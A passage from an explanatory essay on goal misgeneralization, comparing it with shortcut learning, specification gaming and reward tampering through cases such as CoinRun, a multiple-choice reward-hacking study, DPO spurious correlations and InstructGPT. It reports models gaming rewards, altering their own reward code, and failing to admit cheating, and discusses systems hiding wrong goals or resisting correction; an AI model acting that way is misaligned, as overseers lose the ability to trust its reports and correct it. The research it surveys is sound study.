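The researchers conclude that the colour preference came mainly from an arbitrary choice of channel. The failure remains, since most of the agents still moved skilfully towards an object that a designer who wanted lines would not have chosen. But the finding undermines explanations based on what a person would see in the picture, and it makes a single agent weak evidence about others trained in the same way. Of a further 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. At that rate, a developer who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of producing one like it. Ramanauskas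 and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn anything like a real preference for colour or shape.

### Two definitions of a misgeneralized goal

To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, which they write as τ. In one, the path comes from an "agent" that is trying to maximise some reward *R*. In the other, it comes from a "device" that follows some fixed rule *d* without aiming at anything. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over all the possible rewards or rules:

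*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ_d *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

Here η(*R*) and η(*d*) are the probabilities of each reward and each rule before the path is seen. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent's reward in the new setting is low and *p*_agt(τ) is greater than *p*_dev(τ) on average.

A simplified calculation shows why a goal can be the better explanation. Suppose an agent takes a shortest path of 15 steps across a grid of 400 squares. If every square is equally likely to be its goal, the chance that the goal is the square where the path ends is 1 in 400. Even if two moves were equally good at every step, the path would have a probability of 1 in (400 × 2^15), or about 1 in 13 million. If the agent instead followed a separate instruction for each of the 15 squares, with four equally likely moves at each, the probability would be 1 in 4^15, or about 1 in a billion. The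 path is about 80 times more probable if the agent has a goal, because a single destination accounts for all 15 moves.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Smaller numbers in the two middle columns indicate a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log *p*_agt | −log *p*_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
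| Goes to the old place after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random after starting somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula classifies a path to the wrong place as goal-directed and random wandering as not goal-directed. But the researchers generated these paths from simple rules instead of taking them from trained networks, so the results show that the formula can separate clear cases but not that it would classify the CoinRun agent correctly. Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for every possible goal.

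*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out another gap in the definition, which never specifies what counts as low reward. The CoinRun agent clearly qualifies, because it often gets no reward. It is less clear whether an agent that opens every chest, but late, should count.

Shah and colleagues' definition does not require rewards or probabilities, so it also covers systems that did not learn by reinforcement. They say that a model is capable of a task in some setting if it does the task well there or could do so after a little adjustment, such as a better prompt or brief extra training. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the task well without adjustment. Let *C*(*Y*) stand for the tasks that a model is capable of in setting *Y*, and *G*(*Y*) for the goals that its behaviour is consistent with there. A model that does the intended task *X* in training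 misgeneralizes its goal if, in the test setting,

*X* is in *C*(test), *X* is not in *G*(test), and some other goal *X*′ is in *G*(test).

Shah and colleagues' simplest illustration is an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. She likes cheap flights and strongly dislikes stops and night flights, so the score that matches her wishes is −price − 5 × stops − 3 × night, where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. The assistant instead learns the score price − 5 × stops + 2 × night. In the table below, the three training flights come from Shah and colleagues, and the two new ones are invented.

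| Flight | Price | Stops | Night | Intended score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, her choice | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Training | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Training | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| New | 3 | 0 | no | −3 | 3 |
| New | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

Both formulas pick the flight she chose in training, because it was the only one without stops. Of the two new flights, the assistant picks the expensive night flight, which is worse for her. It could book the cheap one if someone changed the three weights in its formula, so it is still capable of the intended task.

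This last condition is the main difference from Langosco and colleagues' definition, and it excludes systems that can no longer do what their designers wanted. The condition can be hard to apply. An agent that looks only at the green channel cannot see a red line on a black background, so whether it is "capable" of reaching one depends on how much retraining counts as a little. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

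### Following the wrong partner

Researchers kept the coin in one place during training and then moved it, so it is fair to object that they engineered the failure. Shah and colleagues accept that many of their own examples were designed to display it, so we can't learn much from them about how often it happens. But the examples can still show that a correct reward is not enough to produce the intended goal. To estimate how common the problem is, Shah and colleagues suggest taking many features that never varied in training, changing them one at a time and counting how many changes lead to a wrong goal.

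One of their cases, the agent that followed its partner round the coloured spheres, is closer to ordinary practice because its developers had not set out to teach it the wrong goal. The agent came from an earlier project on cultural transmission, or learning by watching others. The developers rewarded it for visiting the next correct sphere and penalised it for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present and sometimes vanished partway through, so the agent learned to follow it, remember the order and continue alone.

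Every partner in training took the right route, so "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" led to the same behaviour whenever a partner was present. Shah and colleagues told the two goals apart by pairing the agent with a partner that chose the worst possible order and never left. An agent with the intended goal would have started to explore after the first penalty, but this one kept following the partner and did far worse than it would have by moving at random.

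Under Shah and colleagues' definition, "follow the partner" was in *G*(test) in this experiment. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck, and no goal in *G*(test) replaced the intended one.

The developers also trained the network to predict its partner's position. This complicates the case because the extra training may have made following easier to learn, even though they gave no reward for following. To solve the problem, they proposed training the agent with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn when to follow one.

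Shah and colleagues also apply the term, less convincingly, to an agent that never stops learning. The agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down, and new trees grew more quickly when more were standing. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one and one in a million with none. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest and went for a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave enough trees standing. Shah and colleagues describe the skilled but destructive agent as pursuing "chop trees as fast as possible" instead of "chop trees sustainably". One could equally say that it had not finished learning its task, since it had never experienced the result of chopping too fast.

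### Wrong goals in language models

Language models can show a similar pattern without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked a needless question such as "What's 6?" before answering. The instructions told it to answer once it knew all the variables, but the examples also fitted the rule "always ask at least one question". Shah and colleagues treat OpenAI's InstructGPT as only a possible further case, because the feedback it received may itself have favoured harmful answers.

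A clearer recent demonstration does use reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) trained small open models on 1,266 school-level mathematics problems, converted into multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models earned one reward for choosing the correct answer and another for putting their replies in the required format. The reward for correctness was always accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A. The study then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

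| Model and training | Correct answers | Chose option A |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers shuffled in training | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, answer always A in training | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, answers shuffled in training | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, answer always A in training | 31% | 94% |

Guessing would score 25%. But the models could still do at least some of the mathematics. On one test question, a model had to compare the prices of two boxes of juice. It correctly worked out a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but chose option A, which was 3. Mishra and colleagues measured how often one Qwen model reasoned correctly and then chose the wrong option. This happened in 19% of answers when they checked the final number in the reasoning, and in 66% when another language model judged whether the reasoning was sound. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but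 the corresponding figures were 0% and 6% after training on shuffled answers.

The habit also spread to questions unrelated to mathematics. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. After the biased training, it chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, compared with 4% before. When they swapped the options, it never chose killing. Someone who saw only the first version might have concluded that the model had acquired violent values, but it had learned to prefer option A. Another 200 steps of training on shuffled answers reduced the rate only from 84% to 70%.

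This experiment fits one part of Shah and colleagues' account unusually well, because the juice example shows directly that a model can still do the intended task while failing to act on the result. But Shah and colleagues also look for a nontrivial task that the system does nearly as well as possible. Choosing the letter A hardly qualifies, since it is closer to a fixed habit than to running through a level full of enemies. The researchers also planted an extreme pattern that no careful developer would leave in training data. Even so, the larger Qwen models largely did not learn it and kept high accuracy under the same reward. Size alone was not enough to prevent the failure, since the larger of the two models in the table still collapsed to option A.

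Researchers sometimes use the term "goal misgeneralization" more loosely for language models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups it with emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow kind of example, such as harmful advice or reward hacking, makes it misbehave much more widely. In both, the model learns something broader than, or different from, what its developers expected. But a model trained to give harmful advice does not fit the narrower meaning, which requires that the model received correct feedback.

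### Does it help to say that an agent has a goal?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still object to the word "goal". "The agent runs right" already describes what happens in CoinRun, so "the agent wants to be at the right" may add nothing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by searching inside a network. Shah and colleagues partly avoid this problem by not requiring an inner goal or desire, but an observer must still decide which tasks to look for.

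One reply is that attributing a goal is useful if it predicts behaviour nobody has yet observed. Brown and Young tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using 108 agents in small mazes. They trained each agent to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. Afterwards, they placed every agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

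Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. No such set of scores would fit an agent with circular preferences. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

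They could also predict an agent's preferences from its training. In a simple version of their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level and splits the increase equally between the two features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the level is 4 and an agent trains first on red crosses and then on black crosses.

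| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After red crosses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After red crosses, then black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After black crosses only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At the start of the second stage, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training adds only the 2 points it still lacks, divided between "black" and "cross". The agent keeps the value it learned for red, and it values crosses more and black less than if it had trained only on black crosses. Brown and Young found all three effects in their agents. In this example, the agent would prefer a red cross, worth 5, to the black cross it had trained on most recently, worth 4.

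Their full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and some to be confused with one another. They fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. Describing the agents by what they valued therefore did more than summarize behavior that had already been observed.

This success does not show that the agents wanted anything, or even that the scores measure value in the ordinary sense. An object might score highly because the network can see it easily, as in the colour-channel study, and those scores could still be consistent. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result with the gem. Brown and Young attribute their finding to the type of network they used. They trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so they did not directly test how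 much an agent's preferences depend on the random seed.

Researchers have begun asking similar questions about language model agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one on a grid, changing the layout but not the difficulty. The agent performed as well as before, but it was sensitive to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. The paper also warns that an agent may repeatedly fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, not because it is pursuing a different one. The permeable wall in CoinRun avoided this problem, because the agent only had to stop moving right to stay at the wall.

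## Where do the three kinds of failure overlap?

The mouse that ran to the corner of its maze instead of to the cheese made much the same mistake as the network that sorted stars from moons by their position. In both cases, position predicted the right answer throughout training, and the system learned to use it. Yet researchers call the first case goal misgeneralization and the second shortcut learning.

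A single failure can fit more than one of the three terms because each describes something different. "Shortcut learning" refers to the features a system relies on, "specification gaming" to a fault in the objective its designers gave it, and "goal misgeneralization" to its behaviour when conditions differ from those in training.

The delivery robot that recognises parcels by their brown tape suffered a capability failure when the supplier switched to white tape. Now suppose the supplier keeps the brown tape, but the owners start sealing boxes of rubbish with it too. The robot picks up the rubbish, steers round the furniture and delivers it through the door. It is using the same shortcut as before, but its behaviour now also fits the description of goal misgeneralization.

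### Does the husky classifier have a wrong goal?

In their 2022 paper, Shah and colleagues chose their examples of goal misgeneralization by three criteria. The model must behave well in training and badly in the new setting. It must still show clear capabilities there. It must also do some non-trivial task nearly as well as possible, so that an observer can attribute a goal to it.

The husky classifier meets the first criterion by design, because snow separated the animals only in its training photographs. An appendix to the paper addresses the other two by listing "detect wolves" as the intended goal, "detect snow" as the misgeneralized one and "image feature detection" as the capability. It treats several other classifiers the same way, including one that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Another supposedly identified criminals from their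 faces, but critics suggested that the non-criminals in its photographs were smiling, so its goal might have been to detect smiles. Shah and colleagues write only that such cases can be viewed as goal misgeneralization.

Their formal definition is harder to satisfy. It also requires that the model can do the intended task in the new setting after a little adjustment, and a model can detect image features without being able to recognise wolves. Someone could quickly refit the husky classifier's formula to photographs with varied backgrounds, but the numbers it takes from an early stage of the Inception network may not be enough to tell the animals apart. The classifier is more likely to qualify if the whole of Inception counts as part of the model, but it would take an experiment to find out whether it does.

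The third criterion depends heavily on the word "non-trivial". Any classifier that has learned a shortcut is, by definition, good at detecting the shortcut feature. When the researchers moved the stars and moons, the network could only guess at their shapes, but it could still sort them by position. If sorting by position counted as a goal, every case of shortcut learning would be a case of goal misgeneralization. The husky classifier's task was also fairly easy. It responded to any light background at the bottom of the picture, and a program could do something similar by averaging the brightness of the lowest rows of pixels.

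Langosco and colleagues are more reluctant to extend the term to classifiers. They accept that goal misgeneralization resembles a classifier's use of unreliable features, and call both "a form of competent misgeneralization". But they say capability and goal are hard to separate in a classifier, and illustrate this with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. Researchers still ask whether the errors these cause are bugs or a sign that the network is using real features of the data. Langosco and colleagues' definition covers only reinforcement learning, so it excludes the husky classifier.

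Hubinger and colleagues introduced an older and narrower idea, mesa-optimization, in 2019. It applies only if the learned model searches for ways to achieve an objective it represents internally. Shah and colleagues regard mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization, but they do not require a model to search in this way. The husky classifier clearly would not qualify as a mesa-optimizer, and the CoinRun experiments do not show that the agent would.

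Google DeepMind's 2025 paper defines misalignment broadly enough to include ordinary classifiers. It counts a system as misaligned if its outputs cause harm for a reason its designers would not endorse, provided that the reason lies in the system or its training. One example is a program that rejects loan applications from minority groups more often. If a system told a joke about death to someone at a funeral because nobody had told it about the funeral, the paper would count that as a mistake instead. By this definition, a husky classifier that relied on snow would be misaligned if it caused harm, even though it has nothing resembling an intention.

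### What acting in an environment adds

Judged by the features it used, the CoinRun agent is a case of shortcut learning. The right-hand end of the level was a spurious feature, like the snow in the husky classifier's photos. The agent's failure merits a second name because its behaviour took skill.

Calling the husky classifier's rule a goal adds nothing, because the goal "detect snow" and the rule "answer 'wolf' if there is snow" predict exactly the same outputs. For the CoinRun agent, a goal and a fixed rule predict different behavior. An agent that only held down the button for "right" would run into the first enemy. The actual agent had to jump at different moments in different levels, and the goal "get to the end" predicts that it will do whatever a new level requires.

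Reaching the end is also good evidence that the agent has kept its skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level requires 20 correct decisions in a row. An agent that made each decision correctly 90% of the time would finish only 0.9^20, or about 12%, of levels, so one that keeps finishing must still be very good at the game. A correct label from a classifier is weaker evidence of skill, because the classifier makes only one decision per picture and, with two labels to choose from, would be right half the time by guessing.

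Langosco and colleagues could therefore count the two kinds of failure separately, which nobody can do with a classifier's errors. They recorded a capability failure when an agent died or got stuck, and a goal failure when it reached the end of the level without the coin.

CoinRun is therefore a clear case of both shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization. The husky classifier is a clear case of shortcut learning, but it counts as goal misgeneralization only if that term is defined broadly.

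### What counts as the specification?

CoinRun's designers specified the task correctly only if the specification is just the reward formula. They also chose the training levels, and put the coin in the same place in all of them. After their experiment with the yellow gem, Langosco and colleagues themselves suggest that more varied environments may be necessary "to specify" the intended behaviour. If the choice of levels is part of the specification, the fixed coin was a fault in it, and CoinRun starts to look like specification gaming.

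Google DeepMind's 2025 paper counts training data as part of the specification but still distinguishes specification gaming, which requires an incorrect specification, from goal misgeneralization, which requires only an underspecified one.

One way to apply this division is to compare the scores an agent would have earned in training by pursuing each goal perfectly. The table does this with the invented scores from the earlier boat and coin examples.

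| Training | Intended goal | Unwanted goal | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race with points for targets | 3,000 | 3,600 | incorrect |
| CoinRun, coin always at the end | 10 | 10 | underspecified |
| CoinRun, coin placed at random in 2% of levels | 10 | 9.86 | correct, but only just favours the coin |

CoinRun is not specification gaming even if the levels count as part of the specification, because running to the end never earned more than collecting the coin. The last row is harder to classify because the feedback favours the intended goal only slightly, so an agent might still learn the other one.

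The agent that collected too many shields is an example of this. Shah and colleagues point out that its training contained the information it needed, since apples earned a reward and shields never did. They describe a range of possible goals, from preferring shields only when monsters were present to always preferring them, and the agent ended up somewhere in the middle. Goals can therefore fit the training data to different degrees, and the goal an agent learns also depends on which goals the learning procedure favours.

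Small changes to a story can also change its classification. In 2022, Shah and colleagues imagined an AI system that writes software and learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button, which accepts its changes. They present this as goal misgeneralization because programmers had rewarded the system for the changes they judged better. In a similar story in the 2025 paper, the system's reward depends on how many of its changes the company deploys, even if they contain subtle faults. The reward is now incorrect too, and the 2025 paper describes this path to a dangerous system as a combination of goal misgeneralization and an incorrect reward.

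*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses some of the same words differently. It says that goal misspecification often results from underspecification, whereas misgeneralization comes from training on limited data. Here "underspecification" means that people have not spelled out everything they want to avoid. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold but forgot to exclude his food and his daughter.

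Suppose the delivery robot earns a point per parcel and knocks over potted plants on its way. Bengio and colleagues could call this misspecification, because nobody mentioned the plants. Under Google DeepMind's division, the label depends on whether the training buildings contained plants. If they did, the robot earned more by knocking the plants over than by going round them, so the specification was incorrect. If they didn't, careful and careless robots earned the same, so the task was underspecified. The meaning of "underspecified" therefore varies between papers.

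### InstructGPT and the missing ratings

Even when researchers agree on definitions, they may lack the information to apply them. OpenAI used human preferences to train InstructGPT, a language model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice, such as switching the bar codes on products. GPT-3, an earlier model without this training, had responded to the same question with a list of similar questions. The training had apparently made the model better at answering questions, including one that its designers did not want it to answer.

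Shah and colleagues suspect that few of the training questions were harmful. If so, "give an informative answer" would have fitted the feedback about as well as "give an informative answer unless it would cause harm", and the model's advice on shoplifting would be goal misgeneralization. But during training, OpenAI told the people rating the answers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. They may have preferred such advice to a refusal, in which case the model was doing what the feedback rewarded.

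Suppose 100 labellers had compared the advice with a polite refusal. The model's reply would look the same however they voted, but the kind of failure would depend on their votes. If 70 had preferred the advice, the feedback would have favoured it, and the failure would be specification gaming. If only 30 had, the feedback would have been right on average, and goal misgeneralization would be the better description. If they had split evenly, the feedback would have favoured neither answer.

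A member of the InstructGPT team guessed that the real ratings were quite noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues therefore left the case undecided. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also describes the goal misgeneralization explanation as a conjecture. As developers collect more feedback from more sources, outsiders will probably find it harder to establish what the training rewarded.

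### Reward tampering

In reward tampering, a system takes control of the mechanism that gives it rewards. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a bear cub whose trainer rewards its tricks with fish. While the cub is small, "do the trick" and "get the fish" lead to the same behaviour. Once the bear has grown up and understands its strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. The researchers therefore describe tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

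But tampering also resembles specification gaming, because the system ends up with a very high reward. Suppose that the delivery robot finds where a computer stores its points and changes the number to 1,000,000 without delivering anything. If the signal is the designers' formula, which gives a point for each parcel, the robot has scored 0 and is pursuing something else. But the training procedure uses the stored number, and if that is the signal, the robot has scored a million. Whether this is specification gaming therefore depends on whether the designers specified the formula or the stored number.

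The word "misgeneralization" is also slightly odd here. Bengio and colleagues argue that tampering, though not what the designers wanted, is the correct way for a sufficiently intelligent, reward-maximising system to generalise from its training, because every reward it received came from the stored number.

A 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues produced both specification gaming and misgeneralization. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, the researchers trained language models in settings that allowed minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to alter their own code to change their reward function. The minor gaming resulted from faulty feedback, while altering the code was a form of misgeneralization because the models extended what they had learned to a more serious kind of cheating.

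This combination doesn't fit the strict 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback, but it suggests that a fault in one reward can affect behaviour in settings with a different reward. Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment only as evidence that models can carry out weak forms of tampering in engineered scenarios, which is a fair limit on what it can show.

### One flaw, several names

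All three terms can apply when developers train language models on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose people always prefer the better answer, and better answers are usually longer. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour length, which is shortcut learning from correct labels. The language model may then learn to pad its answers to earn a high score, which is specification gaming. Someone who looks only at the people's choices and the finished language model could call the result goal misgeneralization, since the choices were correct and the model skilfully pursues length.

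*DynaCF* (2026) describes the first two steps, in which training a language model amplifies its reward model's shortcuts and leads to reward hacking. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats reward hacking in these systems as a form of shortcut behaviour. Its method is meant to make the reward model less sensitive to spurious features in general, instead of correcting for length, flattery and others one at a time.

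Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Researchers still use several terms for its failures. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) uses "reward hacking" to mean that a model gets better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones in training without a matching improvement in its performance. This training accuracy differed by about 27% depending on whether the answers came from a single pair of models or a mixture. The study concludes that the single pair supplied extra clues unrelated to quality.

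Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) call much the same problem "policy misgeneralization" in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They connect it to shortcut learning and to the work on CoinRun, and argue that it can happen even if the objective is correct.

### Why more of the same comparisons may not help

Moya and colleagues study a simplified model that scores each answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. Some features determine how good an answer is, while others only go along with quality in the training data. With one feature of each kind, let *q* be how much better the preferred answer is than the rejected one, and let *l* be how much longer it is. If training learns a weight *a* for quality and *b* for length, their approximation says that it settles where

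*a* × mean(*q*²) + *b* × mean(*q* × *l*) = mean(*q*)

*a* × mean(*q* × *l*) + *b* × mean(*l*²) = mean(*l*),

once a constant that controls the strength of training is set to a convenient value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preferred answer is better by 1 point in half of the pairs and by 3 points in the other half. In 80% of the pairs in each half, it is also longer by 1 unit, and in the rest it is shorter by 1 unit. The equations become 5*a* + 1.2*b* = 2 and 1.2*a* + *b* = 0.6, which gives *a* ≈ 0.360 and *b* ≈ 0.169. The model therefore gives length a positive weight, even though people chose the better answer every time.

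This happens because the simplified training pushes the preferred answer's lead towards the same size in every pair. When two answers are similar in quality, quality alone gives too small a lead, and length helps make up the difference. If the model later compares an answer that is better by 1 with one that is longer by 3, the better answer's lead is 0.360 − 3 × 0.169 ≈ −0.15, so the model prefers the worse one. A million more comparisons of the same kind would not change the averages, so both weights would stay the same.

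Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in other ways. In the simplest version, a developer randomly labels one answer in each tie as preferred. Suppose 30% of the pairs are now ties whose answers differ in length by 1. The equations become 3.5*a* + 0.84*b* = 1.4 and 0.84*a* + *b* = 0.42, so *a* rises to about 0.375 and *b* falls to about 0.105. The better answer now leads by 0.375 − 3 × 0.105 = 0.06, so the model ranks it first.

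The proof uses an approximation that holds only while the scores of the two answers are close together. The approximation is rough for the round numbers above, so they illustrate the algebra, not the likely size of the effect. In some exceptions, the weight on length is zero. If every preferred answer in the example were better by exactly 1, the solution would be *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

The objective in such cases may also not always be correct. The proof assumes that people's preferences would stay the same if an answer's length changed but its quality didn't. Yet to show how spurious features arise, Moya and colleagues give the example of labellers who prefer longer answers of the same quality. Such labellers would be rewarding length itself, which is a faulty specification. Flattery raises the same question. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper reports an experiment in which a model's verdict on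 an argument matched the user's stated opinion 80% of the time, and suggests that raters may have rewarded answers that agreed with them.

The experiments do not depend on the proof. In one, the researchers trained a small neural network and tested it on pairs in which they had reversed the link between quality and the spurious features. It chose correctly about 25% of the time with training sets ranging from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy with 32,000 pairs rose to around 70%.

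They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend hotels. Price, star rating, amenities and distance from a convention centre determined which hotel was better. In training, irrelevant details such as street number and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with the better hotel. The researchers then kept, removed or reversed this correlation.

| Training data | Match kept | Match removed | Match reversed |
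|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With added ties that differed little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With added ties that differed a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models trained with ties had more training data, which might explain part of their advantage. But both kinds of ties added the same amount of data, and the ties with larger differences helped more when the match was reversed. The experiment used one small model on an artificial task, so it does not show how well ties would reduce flattery or padding in a commercial system. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) builds on the method by choosing the ties that should most reduce reliance on spurious features.

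### When the name changes the remedy

Whether a failure is called "shortcut learning" or "goal misgeneralization" often makes little practical difference. For both the husky classifier and the CoinRun agent, the remedy is to vary the misleading feature in training, by including wolves without snow and coins in other places. Shah and colleagues note that developers often fail to anticipate which features to vary even in image classification, and expect that anticipating them will be harder for systems that act in the world, where many more things stay constant during training.

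The difference between losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal can matter more. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and estimating how good those results are. Better predictions should make the agent less clumsy, but they can also help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively if its estimates of what is good are biased. For example, a better map would help the delivery robot that heads east get its parcels to the wrong wall sooner.

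The most important difference is whether the feedback was wrong. The robot that swings the door for points would do the same in a thousand other buildings, so its designers have to change the reward. The robot that heads east already has the right reward. Raising it from one point per parcel to ten would not help, because both goals would still earn the same in the old buildings. This robot needs training in buildings with doors on other sides.

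Some remedies work for only one of these robots. Shah and colleagues discuss training several models that all fit the data and asking a person to decide when the models disagree. In the new building, one model might carry the parcel to the door and another to the east wall, so the owners would learn that something was wrong. With the faulty door sensor, the models might all swing the door. The method can also call on a person unnecessarily, because models that fit the same data may disagree about many harmless things.

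InstructGPT shows why a developer might need to know which failure occurred. If labellers had preferred refusals but seen few harmful questions, showing them more would probably have helped. If their instructions had led them to prefer harmful answers, showing them more harmful questions would have made the model worse unless OpenAI had changed the instructions first.

Many systems need both remedies. In a discussion of the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a commenter imagined a case where developers could measure only whether an answer looked good after a quick or a careful check, not whether it was good. According to the reply, ties chosen by the careful check could make a model rely less on whatever fools the quick one, but could not improve the model beyond what the careful check can judge. If a fault fools the careful check too, developers need a better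 standard of judgement rather than more pairs.

A broader objection is that dividing the problem into "outer" and "inner" alignment may make it harder. The division suggests that designers should first write a reward that captures everything they want and then make the system pursue exactly that reward. Each step may be harder than the original problem. If Turner is right that reward shapes behaviour without necessarily becoming the system's target, developers only need training that leads to good behaviour, and an imperfect reward might be enough.

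Making an agent more skilled without fixing a faulty reward can make the outcome worse. In the boat race, a less skilled agent might have finished the course as its designers wanted, despite the faulty reward.

This is a good reason not to treat the division as a plan for building safe systems, but a weaker objection to using the division after a failure, when someone has to decide what to change. Even then, developers cannot stop at the first fault they find because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a system can have both problems, and either one is enough to give it the wrong goal.

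## Which arguments about advanced AI does each example support?

A robot that carries parcels to the wrong wall is a nuisance to its owners. Writers on AI risk use failures like this to support a much larger claim, that advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody chose. The usual argument has five premises:

1. Passing a test does not show that a system has learned what its designers intended.
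2. Strong optimisation of a flawed measure produces behaviour that nobody wanted.
3. A correct reward does not determine which goal a system learns.
4. A capable system with a wrong goal would hide it or resist correction.
5. The result could be catastrophic.

A system can acquire a wrong goal because of a flawed measure or despite a correct reward. The argument needs only one of these two premises, but it always needs the premises about resistance and catastrophe. The premise about tests explains why developers might not notice the problem in time.

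This structure limits how much another example of a wrong goal can add. Suppose, using invented numbers, that flawed measures and misgeneralization each have an independent 50% chance of giving an advanced system a wrong goal. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Suppose also that a system with a wrong goal has a 20% chance of successfully hiding it or resisting correction, and that catastrophe follows in 10% of those cases. The overall risk is 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.5%. If new experiments made it certain that flawed measures lead to wrong goals, the risk would rise only to 2%, whereas doubling the 20% chance would raise it to 3%.

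In the table below, "strong" means that an example clearly shows that the premise is true of at least one real system. It does not mean that the failure is common.

| Example | Tests can mislead | Flawed measures | Correct reward, wrong goal | Hiding or resisting | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank story | illustration only | none | none | none | none |
| Husky classifier | weak | none | weak | none | none |
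| Insect and pneumonia classifiers | strong | none | weak | none | none |
| Boat-racing agent | moderate | strong | none | none | none |
| Language models that cheated on tests | strong | moderate | none | weak | none |
| CoinRun agent | strong | none | strong | none | none |
| Agent that followed its partner round the spheres | strong | none | moderate | none | none |

The husky classifier rates no higher than "weak" because its makers chose photographs that would mislead it, and because it has a goal only if "goal" is defined broadly.

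None of the four best-known cases is direct evidence that a system would hide a wrong goal. The boat and the CoinRun agent both failed visibly, and a few varied training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun failure. Some later results come closer. The small model that learned to choose option A mostly kept the habit through 200 further steps of training, but a habit can persist without the model doing anything to protect it. Models also often failed to admit their cheating to the UK's AI Security Institute, which is a reason to distrust their accounts of their own work but doesn't show that they intended to deceive. Direct evidence would require an experiment in which a system recognises that developers might retrain it and behaves differently for that reason.

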